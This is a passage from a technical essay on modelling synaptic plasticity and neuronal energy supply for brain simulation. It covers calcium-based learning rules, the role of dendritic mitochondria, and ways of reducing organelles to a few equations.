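A simulation with fixed synapses, such as a human-scale run without plasticity, does not need to model the sub-cellular processes behind learning, but it cannot form lasting memories. Adding only short-term plasticity would not be enough. Deperrois and Graupner note in *Short-term depression and long-term plasticity together tune sensitive range of synaptic plasticity* (2020) that short-term changes fade over minutes, while long-term ones last from hours to a lifetime.

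### From calcium to genes

When glutamate reaches a synapse just before the receiving neuron fires, it binds to NMDA receptors there. The neuron's spike also travels back into the dendrites, where it raises the voltage enough to unblock these receptors. Calcium then flows in through them and through other channels that the spike opens. Many excitatory synapses sit on spines, small protrusions from the dendrite, where calcium rises within milliseconds and soon falls again. *Calcium-based plasticity model explains sensitivity of synaptic changes to spike pattern, rate* (Graupner and Brunel, 2012) cites experiments showing that in many cases this calcium is both necessary and sufficient for a lasting change in the synapse.

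Over the next seconds to minutes, the calcium activates two opposing sets of enzymes. Kinases attach phosphate groups to other proteins, which strengthens the synapse (long-term potentiation). Phosphatases remove phosphate groups, which weakens it (long-term depression).

If the kinases have the larger effect, the synapse gains AMPA receptors within minutes and responds more strongly to glutamate. *Activity-dependent mitochondrial ROS signaling regulates recruitment of glutamate receptors to synapses* (Doser, Knight and colleagues, 2024) describes how molecular motors carry vesicles of receptors from the cell body to stock a reserve near the synapse, and how receptors then move between the reserve and the surface.

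A neuron usually has to make new protein to keep a synaptic change for hours, and it makes some of that protein in the dendrite itself. *Translational control in neurovascular brain development*, a review of local protein production, describes early evidence from dendrites that researchers had cut off from their cell bodies. BDNF, a growth factor, could still strengthen synapses on these dendrites, but not when drugs blocked protein synthesis. According to *Mitochondrial Dynamics and mRNA Translation*, new parts for ribosomes, which build proteins, assemble in dendrites within seconds of a dose of BDNF.

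Gene expression in the cell nucleus changes over minutes to hours. Sandberg and Bostrom write that long-term plasticity needs these changes both to respond to particular inputs and to regulate how readily the neuron's synapses change in general. A simulation of ten minutes of learning might need only the receptors already in the dendrite, but a simulation in which learning must last until the next day needs to include the effects of changes in gene expression.

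### Disabling mitochondria in one stretch of dendrite

Protein synthesis uses energy, so a shortage of ATP might prevent a synapse from keeping a change. In *Spatially Stable Mitochondrial Compartments Fuel Local Translation during Plasticity*, Rangaraju, Lauterbach and Schuman (2019) first blocked ATP production in the mitochondria of cultured hippocampal neurons for ten minutes. This stopped protein synthesis in the cell bodies and dendrites. Blocking glycolysis had no effect as long as the mitochondria had fuel. Dendrites therefore differ from the nerve terminals described earlier, where glycolysis supplied much of the energy.

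They then disabled the mitochondria in only 10 to 25 micrometres of a dendrite. They put KillerRed, a protein that produces damaging forms of oxygen under bright light, inside the mitochondria and illuminated that stretch. They stimulated a single spine there by using a laser to release glutamate beside it every two seconds for two minutes, and stimulated a spine on an untreated dendrite in the same way.

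In one pair of spines, the spine on the untreated dendrite widened from 0.82 to 1.28 micrometres over 110 minutes, while the spine on the treated dendrite, where local mitochondria were disabled, stayed at about 0.8. New protein appeared in 71% of stimulated spines on untreated dendrites but in only 24% on treated dendrites. About 29% of spines contained new protein without stimulation, so stimulation seems to have had almost no effect on protein synthesis where the mitochondria were disabled. Putting KillerRed in a different organelle did not interfere with protein synthesis, which suggests that the light and the oxygen damage did not cause the reduction.

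Yet the same local treatment did not reduce protein synthesis in dendrites at rest. A rough calculation suggests that this is because the rest of the cell could easily supply the ATP needed. Rangaraju and colleagues cite estimates that a neuron replaces about 2,670 proteins a minute at the receiving side of its synapses, and that adding each amino acid uses about four ATP molecules. If a typical protein has 500 amino acids, that comes to about 5 million ATP molecules a minute, less than 1% of the 7.1 × 10^8 that Seager and colleagues give for one spike.

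Because so little energy is needed, it is also less certain that the stimulated spines failed for lack of it. The best evidence for an energy shortage comes from neurons with extra creatine kinase, an enzyme that regenerates ATP. In these neurons, 56% of stimulated spines made new protein without working mitochondria nearby. But the recovery was partial, the comparison included as few as nine spines, and no one measured ATP in the spines directly.

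The damage affected stimulated spines up to about 30 micrometres away, but not those 30 to 50 micrometres away. This range is close to the length of the mitochondria, which form stretches of about 30 micrometres and stay in place for more than an hour. A simulation that needed to track this energy supply might need one value for each stretch, which could serve 30 to 300 spines.

Bapat, Purimetla and colleagues (2024) removed VAP, a protein that helps hold mitochondria in place, but left the mitochondria working (*VAP spatially stabilizes dendritic mitochondria to locally support synaptic plasticity*). Stimulated spines grew normally for the first 12 minutes but did not keep the increase between 22 and 62 minutes. This suggests that removing VAP disrupts the later steps, when the spine needs new protein, rather than the calcium signal that starts the change. However, VAP also links the endoplasmic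 reticulum to other organelles and helps transfer fats between them, so the loss of anchoring may not be the only cause.

Both groups used cultured neurons and added forskolin, a drug that switches on one of the cell's kinase pathways. Without it, the spines in the 2019 experiments did not stay enlarged, so we don't know how much natural learning depends on local mitochondria. Disabling a mitochondrion also doesn't show how much the energy supply varies within a healthy dendrite. Mitochondria occupy about half the length of dendrites, so researchers could stimulate spines at different distances from the nearest one, without damaging anything, and see whether the distant spines keep their changes less often. If they don't, the modeller can treat the supply as constant.

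### Mitochondria as part of the signal

Mitochondria might also help determine which synapses change. *Frequency- and spike-timing-dependent mitochondrial Ca2+ signaling regulates the metabolic rate* (Stoler, Stavsky and colleagues, 2022) measured calcium in the mitochondria and cytosol of layer 5 pyramidal cells in slices of mouse cortex. Fifty spikes at 50 per second produced a mitochondrial signal about 3.4 times as large as fifty spikes at 20 per second, although calcium in the cytosol rose only modestly more. The mitochondrial signal reached half its maximum at 38 spikes per second. Small signals decayed with a time constant of less than a second, but large ones also had a slow component with a time constant of about 22 seconds, so the signal lasted long after the fast firing ended.

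They also tested what happens when an input and a spike coincide, as this kind of coincidence strengthens many synapses. A weak input to a dendrite produced no detectable calcium signal. A single spike raised calcium in the dendrite but not in its mitochondria. When the two occurred together, calcium rose sharply at one small spot, probably a single mitochondrion.

Stoler and colleagues think these signals most probably lead to lasting changes in synaptic strength, but they measured calcium and metabolism. Metabolism also sped up more at the higher firing rate, so the mitochondrion could instead be raising ATP production for a change that other chemistry has already started. In *Calcium signaling in postsynaptic mitochondria*, Feofilaktova, Kushnireva and colleagues (2025) favour a role of this kind, in which calcium matches the ATP supply to local activity, but they say some proposed mechanisms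 are still hypothetical.

More direct evidence that mitochondria have a signalling role comes from *C. elegans*, a transparent worm about a millimetre long. Doser and colleagues used light to activate a pair of neurons in living worms and found that the neurons' mitochondria took up calcium and then produced more reactive oxygen species, forms of oxygen that react readily with other molecules. Cells also use these as signals, and in the worms they reduced the delivery of glutamate receptors to synapses. Mutant worms without the mitochondrial calcium uniporter had far more receptors at their synapses, and the receptors reached the cell surface more than twice as fast.

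So activity seems to make these mitochondria restrain the synapse, which could prevent it from becoming too strong. The evidence is less clear for a sudden loss of uptake, because blocking the uniporter with a drug caused only a small increase in the number of receptors that was not statistically significant. The much larger effect in the mutants may include changes that built up as the worms developed.

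Disabling mitochondria in a hippocampal dendrite prevented a spine from growing, whereas in the worm, stopping mitochondria from taking up calcium let synapses gain receptors. These results are compatible because the first treatment stops everything mitochondria do and the second mainly interrupts a signal. Together, they make it hard to represent the effect of mitochondria on learning with a single number.

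### The endoplasmic reticulum

Learning changes where the endoplasmic reticulum can add to a calcium signal. Tsuboi and Hirabayashi describe folded stacks of reticulum that often appear in large spines, including spines that have grown during long-term potentiation. Two synapses of equal strength could therefore respond differently to the next burst of input if only one has a stack in its spine.

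*Loss of Ryanodine Receptor 2 impairs neuronal activity-dependent remodeling of dendritic spines* studied mice lacking one of the channels through which the store releases calcium. Without this channel, activity no longer remodelled spines normally. In the hippocampus of awake, resting mice, cells without the channel had a median of 6.2 calcium events a minute, compared with 1.6 in normal mice.

It is unclear whether the spines changed abnormally because they lacked released calcium or because the neurons were firing much more. The researchers regard the extra activity as the neuron's compensation for losing the channel. A simulation without the channel would not compensate, just as one without the uniporter would not, so its neurons might become quieter where the real ones became more active.

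The cell's internal calcium store may matter less for other signals. When Stoler and colleagues blocked the store's release channels in cortical slices, the mitochondria still took up about as much calcium after spikes, because most of that calcium came from outside the cell.

### Rules based on spike timing

Most simulators that include long-term plasticity represent this chemistry with a rule for changing each synapse's strength. The simplest common kind uses only the time between a spike arriving at the synapse and a spike in the receiving neuron. If $\Delta t$ is the second time minus the first, the change in strength is

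$$\Delta w = \begin{cases} A_+\,e^{-\Delta t/\tau_+} & \text{if } \Delta t > 0 \\ -A_-\,e^{\Delta t/\tau_-} & \text{if } \Delta t < 0. \end{cases}$$

An input that arrives just before the neuron fires becomes stronger, and one that arrives just after becomes weaker. The constants $A_+$ and $A_-$ set the size of the changes, and $\tau_+$ and $\tau_-$ set how quickly the effect fades as the spikes get further apart in time. This rule fits classic experiments on cultured hippocampal neurons. It requires no information about dendrites or calcium, so a point neuron can use it.

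A rule that adds up a fixed contribution from each pairing of an input with a spike can't explain how learning changes with firing rate. In slices of visual cortex, pairs in which the input came 10 milliseconds before the spike had no significant effect at very low rates, and pairs in the reverse order weakened the synapse. At high rates, both kinds of pair strengthened it. Contributions that are zero or negative at low rates can't add up to strengthening at high rates. More elaborate rules that use three spikes at a time or include the neuron's voltage fit many more experiments, but Graupner and Brunel object that the parameters of these rules are hard to relate to anything physical in the synapse.

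The classic result may also depend on laboratory conditions. According to *A stochastic model of hippocampal synaptic plasticity with geometrical readout*, researchers could not reproduce it in hippocampal slices when the fluid around the cells contained a natural amount of calcium. The same pairings had no effect or only weakened synapses when calcium was below 1.8 millimolar, and produced both strengthening and weakening only above 2.5 millimolar. Inglebert and Debanne (2021), in *Calcium and Spike Timing-Dependent Plasticity*, note that most experiments used more calcium than the living brain contains, so it is unclear whether the resulting rules apply there. A simulation that copies the classic curve might therefore change its synapses more readily than a living brain does.

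### Rules based on calcium

Graupner and Brunel replaced the timing curve with two calcium thresholds. Their rule stores the state of a synapse as $\rho$, which runs from 0 (weak) to 1 (strong) and changes according to

$$\tau\frac{d\rho}{dt} = -\rho(1-\rho)(\rho_\star-\rho) + \gamma_p(1-\rho)\,\Theta[c-\theta_p] - \gamma_d\,\rho\,\Theta[c-\theta_d] + \text{Noise}(t).$$

Here $c$ is the calcium concentration in the spine. The function $\Theta$ is 1 when the quantity in brackets is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. Calcium above $\theta_p$ pushes the synapse towards 1 at rate $\gamma_p$, and calcium above $\theta_d$ pushes it towards 0 at rate $\gamma_d$. These two terms stand in for the kinases and phosphatases. The noise term, which acts only when calcium is above a threshold, represents randomness in transmitter release and ion channels. (Graupner and Brunel later corrected its formula, as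 Schmitt (2022) points out in *Example*, a short program that runs the rule.)

When the synapse is quiet, the first term dominates and slowly moves $\rho$ to 0 if it is below $\rho_\star$, which Graupner and Brunel set to 0.5, and to 1 if it is above. This lets the synapse keep a change in strength. *A generalized mathematical framework for the calcium control hypothesis* explains that synaptic strengths in an earlier calcium rule eventually drifted towards zero even when calcium was too low to cause depression.

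Each spike arriving at the synapse adds $C_{pre}$ to the calcium, each spike in the receiving neuron adds $C_{post}$, and the calcium then decays exponentially. Take $C_{pre} = 1$, $C_{post} = 2$, $\theta_d = 1$ and $\theta_p = 1.3$, which are among the values that Graupner and Brunel use, and suppose the decay has a time constant of 20 milliseconds. A spike in the receiving neuron alone keeps calcium above $\theta_d$ for 20 × ln 2, or 13.9 milliseconds, and above $\theta_p$ for 20 × ln(2/1.3), or 8.6. If many identical pairs arrive, $\rho$ moves towards

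$$\bar{\rho} = \frac{\gamma_p t_p}{\gamma_p t_p + \gamma_d t_d},$$

where $t_p$ and $t_d$ are the times that calcium spends above the two thresholds during each pair. Setting $\gamma_p$ to 1.61 times $\gamma_d$ makes $\bar{\rho}$ equal 0.5 when the two spikes are far apart, so they have no overall effect.

| When calcium from the input arrives | Time above $\theta_d$ (ms) | Time above $\theta_p$ (ms) | $\bar{\rho}$ | Effect |
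|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long before or after the neuron's spike | 13.9 | 8.6 | 0.50 | None |
| 10 ms before | 19.2 | 13.9 | 0.54 | Strengthens |
| 40 ms after | 18.7 | 8.6 | 0.43 | Weakens |

The rule produces the effect of spike order without using order directly. The total time above the depression threshold is almost the same in the last two rows, and the difference in outcome comes from the extra time above the higher threshold. Each pair changes $\rho$ very little, so $\rho$ crosses 0.5 only after many repetitions.

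The same equation explains the effect of firing rate. At high rates, calcium from one pair remains when the next arrives, so the total spends more time above $\theta_p$. With parameters fitted to the visual cortex data, the rule strengthened the synapse at every spike timing once pairs came more than 29 times a second. The rule also reproduced the effect of a synapse's position on the dendrite. A backward-travelling spike weakens on its way to distant branches, and reducing $C_{post}$ to 30% of its value to mimic this turned strengthening into weakening, as in experiments. Graupner and Brunel also fitted the rule to results from hippocampal cultures and slices, in experiments that used bursts or groups of three and four spikes.

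They used different parameters for each type of tissue. That may reflect real differences in calcium, since a single spike seems to let more calcium into cultured cells than into cells in slices. But it means a modeller can't apply one set of values to the whole brain. *A calcium-based plasticity model for predicting long-term potentiation and depression* applied the rule to a detailed model of cortical tissue and found that no fixed pair of thresholds could suit every synapse, even among connections of the same type, because calcium behaves differently at each synapse depending on the synapse's position and properties.

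The rule also simply adds the calcium from the two sources, but the real total can be larger because the spike helps to unblock the NMDA receptors. A compartment model can calculate this interaction and pass the resulting calcium to the rule. *Plastic Arbor*, a software framework for simulating branched neurons, includes the rule for this purpose.

*Assemblies, synapse clustering, and network topology interact with plasticity* simulated calcium-based plasticity at millions of synapses in a detailed model of cortex, using the low calcium levels found in living brains. Only a small share of the synapses changed much, yet the network's responses became more specific to each stimulus pattern. Firing rates stayed stable without any separate mechanism to control them. The changes depended partly on which synapses were clustered together on a dendrite, and a network of point neurons would not represent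 that clustering.

A modeller would probably have to represent dendritic mitochondria somewhere other than in $c$. Rangaraju and colleagues found that disabling mitochondria did not alter a stimulated spine's calcium response. Bapat and colleagues found normal spine calcium in neurons without VAP, and Doser and colleagues found no significant change in calcium in the worm's dendrites when mitochondria stopped taking it up. In all three cases, plasticity changed but the measured calcium signal did not. Changing the rate of calcium removal could stand in for mitochondria at the calyx of Held, but it would miss these effects. The modeller would need to adjust $\gamma_p$ or add a variable that determines whether a new synaptic change lasts.

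### Networks of chemical reactions

A third approach is to simulate the enzymes themselves. Sandberg and Bostrom cite models with more than 30 substances, out of about 200 that researchers had linked to synaptic plasticity by 2008. Each substance has a concentration and an equation for how fast it forms and disappears. The modeller can therefore remove one kinase or add a drug and predict the result, which isn't possible with a calcium-threshold rule unless somebody first measures how the drug changes the rule's parameters.

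The extra detail requires modellers to measure or fit many reaction rates. A spine is also so small that it may contain only a few molecules of an important substance. *Synaptic Plasticity Is Predicted by Spatiotemporal Firing Rate Patterns*, for example, uses calcium thresholds of 0.33 micromolar for weakening and 0.53 micromolar for strengthening. In a spine of 0.1 femtolitres, those concentrations correspond to about 20 and 32 free calcium ions. With so few ions, a smooth equation for the average concentration can give the wrong answer, and the modeller has to simulate random events.

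Sandberg and Bostrom describe reaction networks that could store a memory because they have two stable states in a large volume, but randomness destroys that stability below about a femtolitre. Real synapses presumably avoid this by grouping molecules into complexes or confining them to membranes, so a model with every reaction but no spatial structure might be less reliable than a real synapse. The simulation might need only the statistics of these complexes, without tracking each one.

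Many of the 200 substances may also do the same few jobs in parallel, such as detecting the right input pattern or maintaining a change afterwards. If so, having so many makes the synapse more robust, but a simulation doesn't need a separate variable for each one.

### How many variables a synapse needs

Sandberg and Bostrom thought it very likely that a single stored strength per synapse is too simple, and that "a handful of state variables" would cover most observed phenomena. They also warned that nobody knew whether every form of plasticity could be simulated without also simulating the gene network behind it. The 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues did not settle this, because it covers plasticity only briefly.

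The suggestion works well for changes that happen over minutes. Graupner and Brunel's rule needs only $\rho$ and a calcium value, and it accounts for a wide range of experiments. But most of those experiments stimulated a synapse for minutes at most, so they provide little evidence about what happens to the synapse over the following days. In the equation, once $\rho$ rises above 0.5, it moves to 1 without any new protein. The spines in neurons without VAP grew normally and then lost the increase, which suggests that starting a change and keeping it are separate processes. A model would need at least one more variable to represent both.

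Background activity can also erode stored changes, and *Memory Maintenance in Synapses with Calcium-Based Plasticity* examines how. A changed synapse is useful as a memory only if the change survives the brain's normal firing. In an active network, changes may fade too quickly even under a plasticity rule that matches an experiment on a quiet slice.

Synapses also affect their neighbours. In normal neurons, Bapat and colleagues saw unstimulated spines grow when they were within about 15 micrometres of a stimulated one. Sandberg and Bostrom mention an experiment in which strengthening one synapse made others within 10 micrometres easier to strengthen for about ten minutes. A learning rule that treats each synapse separately misses these effects, but a variable shared by the synapses on each short stretch of dendrite might capture them.

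Simulating gene expression would add less computation than its complexity suggests, because a neuron has one nucleus and, by the earlier figures for the human brain, about 1,200 synapses. Tracking 1,000 gene-related quantities per neuron would add fewer variables than tracking one more per synapse, and a program could update them rarely. The harder problem is finding out how these quantities affect one another and the synapses.

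Some of that network may be replaceable too. For instance, gene expression drives the brain's daily rhythm, which affects many brain functions. A simulation of a month would have to include the rhythm, but if its timing and effects are regular enough, a 24-hour clock that adjusts a few parameters could replace the genes.

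## Replacing an organelle with a few equations

If an ablation test shows that a mitochondrion's effects change the target output, the simulation has to let those effects vary, but it may not need to model the mitochondrion in detail. The rest of the cell responds mainly to the calcium a mitochondrion takes up and the ATP it supplies, so a few equations that get these amounts right could replace a detailed model of its interior. A modeller can choose how much detail to keep in this reduced description.

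| Description of one mitochondrion | What the program stores |
|---|---|
| Individual molecules in a reconstructed shape | The position and state of tens of thousands of molecules |
| Concentrations that follow differential equations | About 20 variables |
| One slow variable | One number, such as the local ATP level |
| A fixed parameter | Nothing that changes during the run |

### From single molecules to a constant

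*Mitochondrial morphology provides a mechanism for energy buffering at synapses* (Garcia, Bartol and colleagues, 2019) simulates individual molecules in a mitochondrion from a nerve terminal in a mouse's cerebellum. The mitochondrion, reconstructed from electron microscopy, was 0.8 micrometres long and had 45 folds in its inner membrane. In the simulation, ATP and ADP molecules move at random and can react when they meet one of 3,800 ATP synthases, which turn ADP into ATP, or one of 20,000 transporters, which exchange ATP and ADP across the inner membrane. For comparison, the researchers described the same reactions with 21 differential equations, which track how many molecules are in each state but not where they are.

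The two versions almost agreed when the mitochondrion was sealed off and settling towards equilibrium. When ADP could flow in and ATP could flow out, the result depended on where the transporters were. If they were near the outer membrane, the equations still gave about the right export. If they were deep in the folds, ATP had to diffuse out through necks about 25 nanometres wide, and only about half as much reached the surrounding fluid. Experiments have not shown which arrangement is correct.

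Garcia and colleagues then placed the mitochondrion in its terminal and briefly raised ATP use to imitate spikes. The equations gave a net production of about 38 ATP molecules per millisecond, compared with 31 or 26 in the molecular simulations, depending on the transporters' position. Ignoring the shape therefore overestimated production by roughly 20 to 50%. The swings in the terminal's ATP were also only 70 to 85% as large in the molecular simulations as with the equations, because the folds hold some ATP in reserve.

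A modeller could correct much of this error by lowering a rate constant in the equations. The error is also small compared with the uncertainty about how much ATP a synaptic mitochondrion makes. The three versions produced between 56,000 and 95,000 molecules per second, while the researchers cite earlier estimates of about 600,000 and 700,000.

A later model, in Garcia, Gupta and colleagues (2023), *Mitochondrial morphology governs ATP production rate*, addresses a different risk. When a set of reactions forms a closed loop, thermodynamics restricts its rate constants:

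$$\frac{\text{product of forward constants}}{\text{product of backward constants}} = e^{\Delta G/RT},$$

where $\Delta G$ is the free energy that drives the loop, $R$ is the gas constant and $T$ is the temperature. If a modeller fits each constant separately and ignores this rule, the model mitochondrion may make ATP with no source of energy. The 2023 model obeys the rule. Under the conditions its developers simulated, the production of ATP limited how much reached the rest of the cell, and its export did not. A simpler model for those conditions could therefore keep an equation for production and leave out the export steps.

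To reduce the mitochondrion to a single slow variable, the modeller can assume that the faster reactions inside it are always at their steady state. Bossard and colleagues describe models of brain regions that use the same method, in which only the slow opening and closing of NMDA receptors remains. For ATP, a simple version is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \frac{A_0 - A}{\tau_A}, \qquad \text{with } A \to A - q \text{ at each spike}.$$

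Here $A$ is the ATP concentration, $A_0$ is its resting value, $\tau_A$ sets how quickly production restores ATP, and $q$ is the amount each spike uses. At a steady $r$ spikes per second, the average level settles at $A_0 - q r \tau_A$. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 spikes per second lower ATP by 0.15 millimolar, the fall that Straub and colleagues measured in large cerebellar terminals. The equation then gives a fall of 0.006 millimolar at 2 spikes per second. If a change this small doesn't affect the target, the modeller can fix $A$ at $A_0$ in quiet terminals instead of storing it as a variable.

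### Contacts with the endoplasmic reticulum

Leung, Ohadi and colleagues (2021) show in *Systems modeling predicts that mitochondria ER contact sites regulate the postsynaptic energy* that which parts of an organelle a modeller can leave out depends on the output. They simulated a short stretch of dendrite with two spines, a mitochondrion and some endoplasmic reticulum, calculating concentrations at each point in space without following individual molecules. Glutamate arrived at one spine once a second for five seconds. In one version, the endoplasmic reticulum touched 10% of the mitochondrion's surface and could pass calcium to it directly, while in the other there was no contact.

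Calcium in the stimulated spine peaked at about 5.5 micromolar, with almost no difference due to the contact. But inside the mitochondrion, calcium and ATP both rose higher with the contact, and more ATP became available in the surrounding fluid. Longer mitochondria supplied more ATP to the fluid, while those only 0.3 micrometres long barely raised the ATP level there in most of the simulations, whatever the area of contact.

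A learning rule that depends only on calcium in the spine could therefore ignore these contacts. A model of the dendrite's energy supply could represent them as a stronger rise in ATP production after activity. The model might not need to track where the calcium is, since slowing calcium diffusion 100-fold only slightly delayed the ATP response. Calcium and ATP in the mitochondrion also changed more smoothly than calcium at the contact, so they are good candidates for slow variables.

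These are predictions from simplified shapes, and nobody has tested the reductions I have drawn from them in a larger network.

The longest mitochondrion in the model was 1.2 micrometres, while the median length in real dendrites is about 2.5 micrometres. The model also leaves out voltage-gated calcium channels, so it can't show what happens when the neuron itself fires.

### A terminal with and without a mitochondrion

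Replacing a nerve terminal with equations adds even less computation, because many simulations already include equations for short-term plasticity. *Neural Networks with Dynamic Synapses* (Tsodyks, Pawelzik and Markram, 1998) describes a common choice, the Tsodyks–Markram model. In this model, each synapse has a limited supply of resources, and each spike uses a fraction of what is available. The documentation for NESTML's *tsodyks_synapse*, a simulator version of the model, describes the resources as vesicles ready for release and the fraction as the release probability.

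Let $x_n$ be the share of resources available at spike $n$ and $u_n$ the fraction that the spike uses. The response is proportional to $u_n x_n$. If the next spike comes after an interval $\Delta t$, then

$$u_{n+1} = U + u_n(1-U)\,e^{-\Delta t/\tau_f},$$
$$x_{n+1} = 1 - \left[1 - x_n(1-u_n)\right]e^{-\Delta t/\tau_r}.$$

The first spike after a long rest uses a fraction $U$ of the resources. Each further spike raises $u$, which then decays with time constant $\tau_f$. The used resources recover with time constant $\tau_r$. The second equation assumes that each pulse of transmitter is much shorter than the recovery time.

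Tsodyks and colleagues suggest that the rise in $u$ could reflect calcium building up in the terminal. A mitochondrion that removes calcium faster would then shorten $\tau_f$, and it might also lower $U$. They use $U = 0.03$, $\tau_f = 530$ milliseconds and $\tau_r = 130$ milliseconds for connections from pyramidal cells to inhibitory cells. The example below uses these values for a terminal without a mitochondrion. For a terminal with a mitochondrion, it uses illustrative values, with $\tau_f$ halved and, in the last column, $U$ also lowered by 10%.

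At 20 spikes per second, $\Delta t$ is 50 milliseconds. In the terminal without a mitochondrion, the second spike has $u_2 = 0.03 + 0.03 \times 0.97 \times e^{-50/530} = 0.056$ and $x_2 = 1 - 0.03 \times e^{-50/130} = 0.980$, so it releases 5.5% of the resources. Repeating the calculation gives the release for each later spike in the train.

| Spike | No mitochondrion | Mitochondrion, shorter $\tau_f$ | Mitochondrion, shorter $\tau_f$ and lower $U$ |
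|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 5.5% | 5.3% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 7.0% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 9.2% | 8.2% | 7.4% |
| 5 | 10.4% | 9.0% | 8.3% |
| Total | 35.7% | 32.5% | 29.5% |

When only $\tau_f$ differs, the two terminals release the same amount at first, but by the fifth spike the one without a mitochondrion releases about 16% more. If the train continues, release settles at 16.5% per spike without a mitochondrion, about 44% higher than the 11.5% with one. Vaccaro and colleagues measured a release signal about 39% larger in terminals without mitochondria over 200 spikes. They used different synapses, so the close match is partly luck, but it suggests that halving $\tau_f$ is a plausible guess.

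The early part of the train fits less well. Vaccaro and colleagues found no difference in calcium after 10 spikes, while release in the example differs from the second spike onwards. Mitochondrial uptake rises steeply with calcium, so a better version might use

$$\frac{1}{\tau_f} = \frac{1}{\tau_0} + k u^2,$$

with $u$ standing in for calcium and $k$ set to zero where there is no mitochondrion. The mitochondrion would then have little effect until $u$ had built up. This adds a few operations per spike but no new state variable.

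At other synapses, the modeller may have to change a different parameter. In Billups and Forsythe's experiment at the calyx of Held, the response recovered to 81% of its original size half a second after a burst, but to only 40% when mitochondrial uptake was blocked. If the burst had used up all the resources and $u$ had returned to its starting value, these figures would correspond to a $\tau_r$ of about 300 milliseconds normally and 980 with uptake blocked. Changing $\tau_f$ would not reproduce this result.

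In the basic version, terminals with and without a mitochondrion store the same two variables and need the same operations. They differ only in their parameters, and one bit per synapse is enough to select the right set.

### Updating slow variables less often

Between spikes, the Tsodyks–Markram equations have an exact solution, so a program can wait until the next spike arrives to update a synapse. With this event-driven updating, a synapse that receives one spike per second needs one update per second, instead of 10,000 with 0.1-millisecond time steps.

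A quantity that changes continuously but slowly can have its own, longer time step. Suppose ATP returns to its resting level with a time constant of 10 seconds (an illustrative value). In 0.1 milliseconds, it moves only 0.001% of the way back, so updating it that often is mostly wasted work. In 100 milliseconds it moves about 1%, still a small change. If each update takes 10 operations, the longer step reduces the work from 100,000 operations per second to 100.

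The simplest option is for the voltage equations to use the last calculated value of ATP until the next update. This works if ATP changes little between updates and the voltage isn't too sensitive to it. A modeller can check by halving the ATP time step and seeing whether the target output changes.

### Joining electrical and metabolic models

The main link between a neuron's spikes and its energy supply is the sodium–potassium pump, which uses ATP to remove the sodium that spikes let in. Jolivet, Coggan and colleagues (2015) used this link in *Multi-timescale Modeling of Activity-Dependent Metabolic Coupling in the Neuron-Glia-Vasculature Ensemble* to join a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron to a model of its metabolism. Their 33 equations also cover a blood vessel and an astrocyte, a support cell that helps supply neurons with fuel. The program uses 0.1-millisecond steps while the neuron is spiking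 and 1-second steps starting one second after the stimulation ends.

The model was fitted to measurements from brain slices and then tested against recordings from living rats. It predicted that oxygen in the tissue would dip by 1.7% when stimulation began and then rise 17.7% above its starting level. The measured changes were 1.8% and 19.9%. This is good evidence for the metabolic part of the model, though it doesn't test whether metabolism changes the spikes.

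In a 20-second simulation, the neuron's ATP fell very little, partly because phosphocreatine, another energy-carrying molecule, replenished it. The model's pump also depends only weakly on ATP near its normal level of 2.2 millimolar. By its equation, a 5% fall in ATP would slow the pump by about 1%. Jolivet and colleagues' results suggest that a model could often hold ATP constant for ordinary stimulation like this.

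The Blue Brain Project, a Swiss programme that built detailed simulations of rodent brain tissue, extended this approach to a network. Farina, Cattabiani and colleagues (2025), in *A multiscale electro-metabolic model of a rat neocortical circuit*, gave each of 27,962 branched neurons its own set of 183 metabolic equations. The electrical model advances in steps of 0.025 milliseconds and the metabolic model in steps of 100, so there are 4,000 electrical steps for each metabolic one. At the end of each 100 milliseconds, the program combines their results:

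$$A_{new} = A_{electrical} + A_{metabolic} - A_{old}.$$

For example, suppose ATP starts at 1.38 millimolar, the electrical model uses enough to lower it to 1.33, and the metabolic model makes enough to raise it to 1.41. The new level is 1.33 + 1.41 − 1.38, or 1.36. If the interval were too long, the electrical model could run out of ATP before the metabolic model replaced it.

The metabolism still takes substantial computing time even though it is updated less often. In a run of three simulated seconds, the electrical part took 2 hours 16 minutes and the metabolic part 1 hour 43 minutes. The metabolic equations mix very fast and very slow reactions, so each long step requires a more elaborate calculation than a voltage update does. A single slow variable would avoid most of that work. Bossard and colleagues point out that adding detail within each unit of a model mainly multiplies the compute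 by a constant, without changing how it grows with network size. For a whole brain, that constant depends on how many cells or synapses need the extra variables.

Farina and colleagues also ran the network with ATP fixed at 1.38 millimolar, which amounts to an ablation test. Some neurons fired at different times in the two runs, but Nolte and colleagues found that almost any small change alters spike times in a detailed cortical network. The difference in firing rates is more useful. Rates were higher when less ATP was available, because a slower pump let sodium build up. Applying the decision rule to this difference would require repeating both runs many times.

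Point neurons can include energy much more cheaply. Fardet and Levina (2020), in *Simple models including energy and spike constraints reproduce complex activity patterns*, added one energy variable, $\epsilon$, to the LIF neuron. Its resting voltage becomes

$$E_L = E_0 + (E_u - E_0)\left(1 - \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon_0}\right),$$

where $E_0$ is the resting voltage at the normal energy level $\epsilon_0$, and $E_u$ is the resting voltage with no energy left. Each spike uses a fixed amount of energy, and the neuron can't fire if $\epsilon$ is below a minimum. In the main version, $E_u$ is higher than $E_0$, so a tired cell moves closer to its firing threshold.

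Other models make the opposite assumption. *Low-Dimensional Models of “Neuro-Glio-Vascular Unit” for Describing Neural Dynamics* reduces a five-variable model to three variables, and its neuron becomes harder to excite when ATP is low because the threshold rises. *Network Model With Reduced Metabolic Rate Predicts Spatial Synchrony of Neuronal Activity* adds a current that imitates potassium channels controlled by ATP. Real neurons have both mechanisms. A failing pump tends to raise the voltage, while these potassium channels open when ATP is low and lower the voltage. A modeller therefore has to determine which effect is stronger in the cell being modelled, because a single energy variable with the wrong sign could be worse than none. Fardet and Levina also caution that $\epsilon$ does not correspond quantitatively to any biological measurement, so ATP recordings alone can't supply its values.

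### When a reduced description fails

Feedback can amplify a small change in energy. If low ATP slows the pump and this makes the cell fire more, the cell uses even more ATP. With some parameter values, the neuron that Fardet and Levina modelled has two stable resting states, one with high energy and low voltage and the other with low energy and higher voltage. A strong input can move it from one state to the other, where it stays after the input ends. A model with constant ATP would return to the same resting state every time. To check for this problem, a modeller can slowly increase the input to the detailed model, then slowly decrease it. If the cell behaves differently at the same input on the way down, the reduced model needs a variable that depends on past input.

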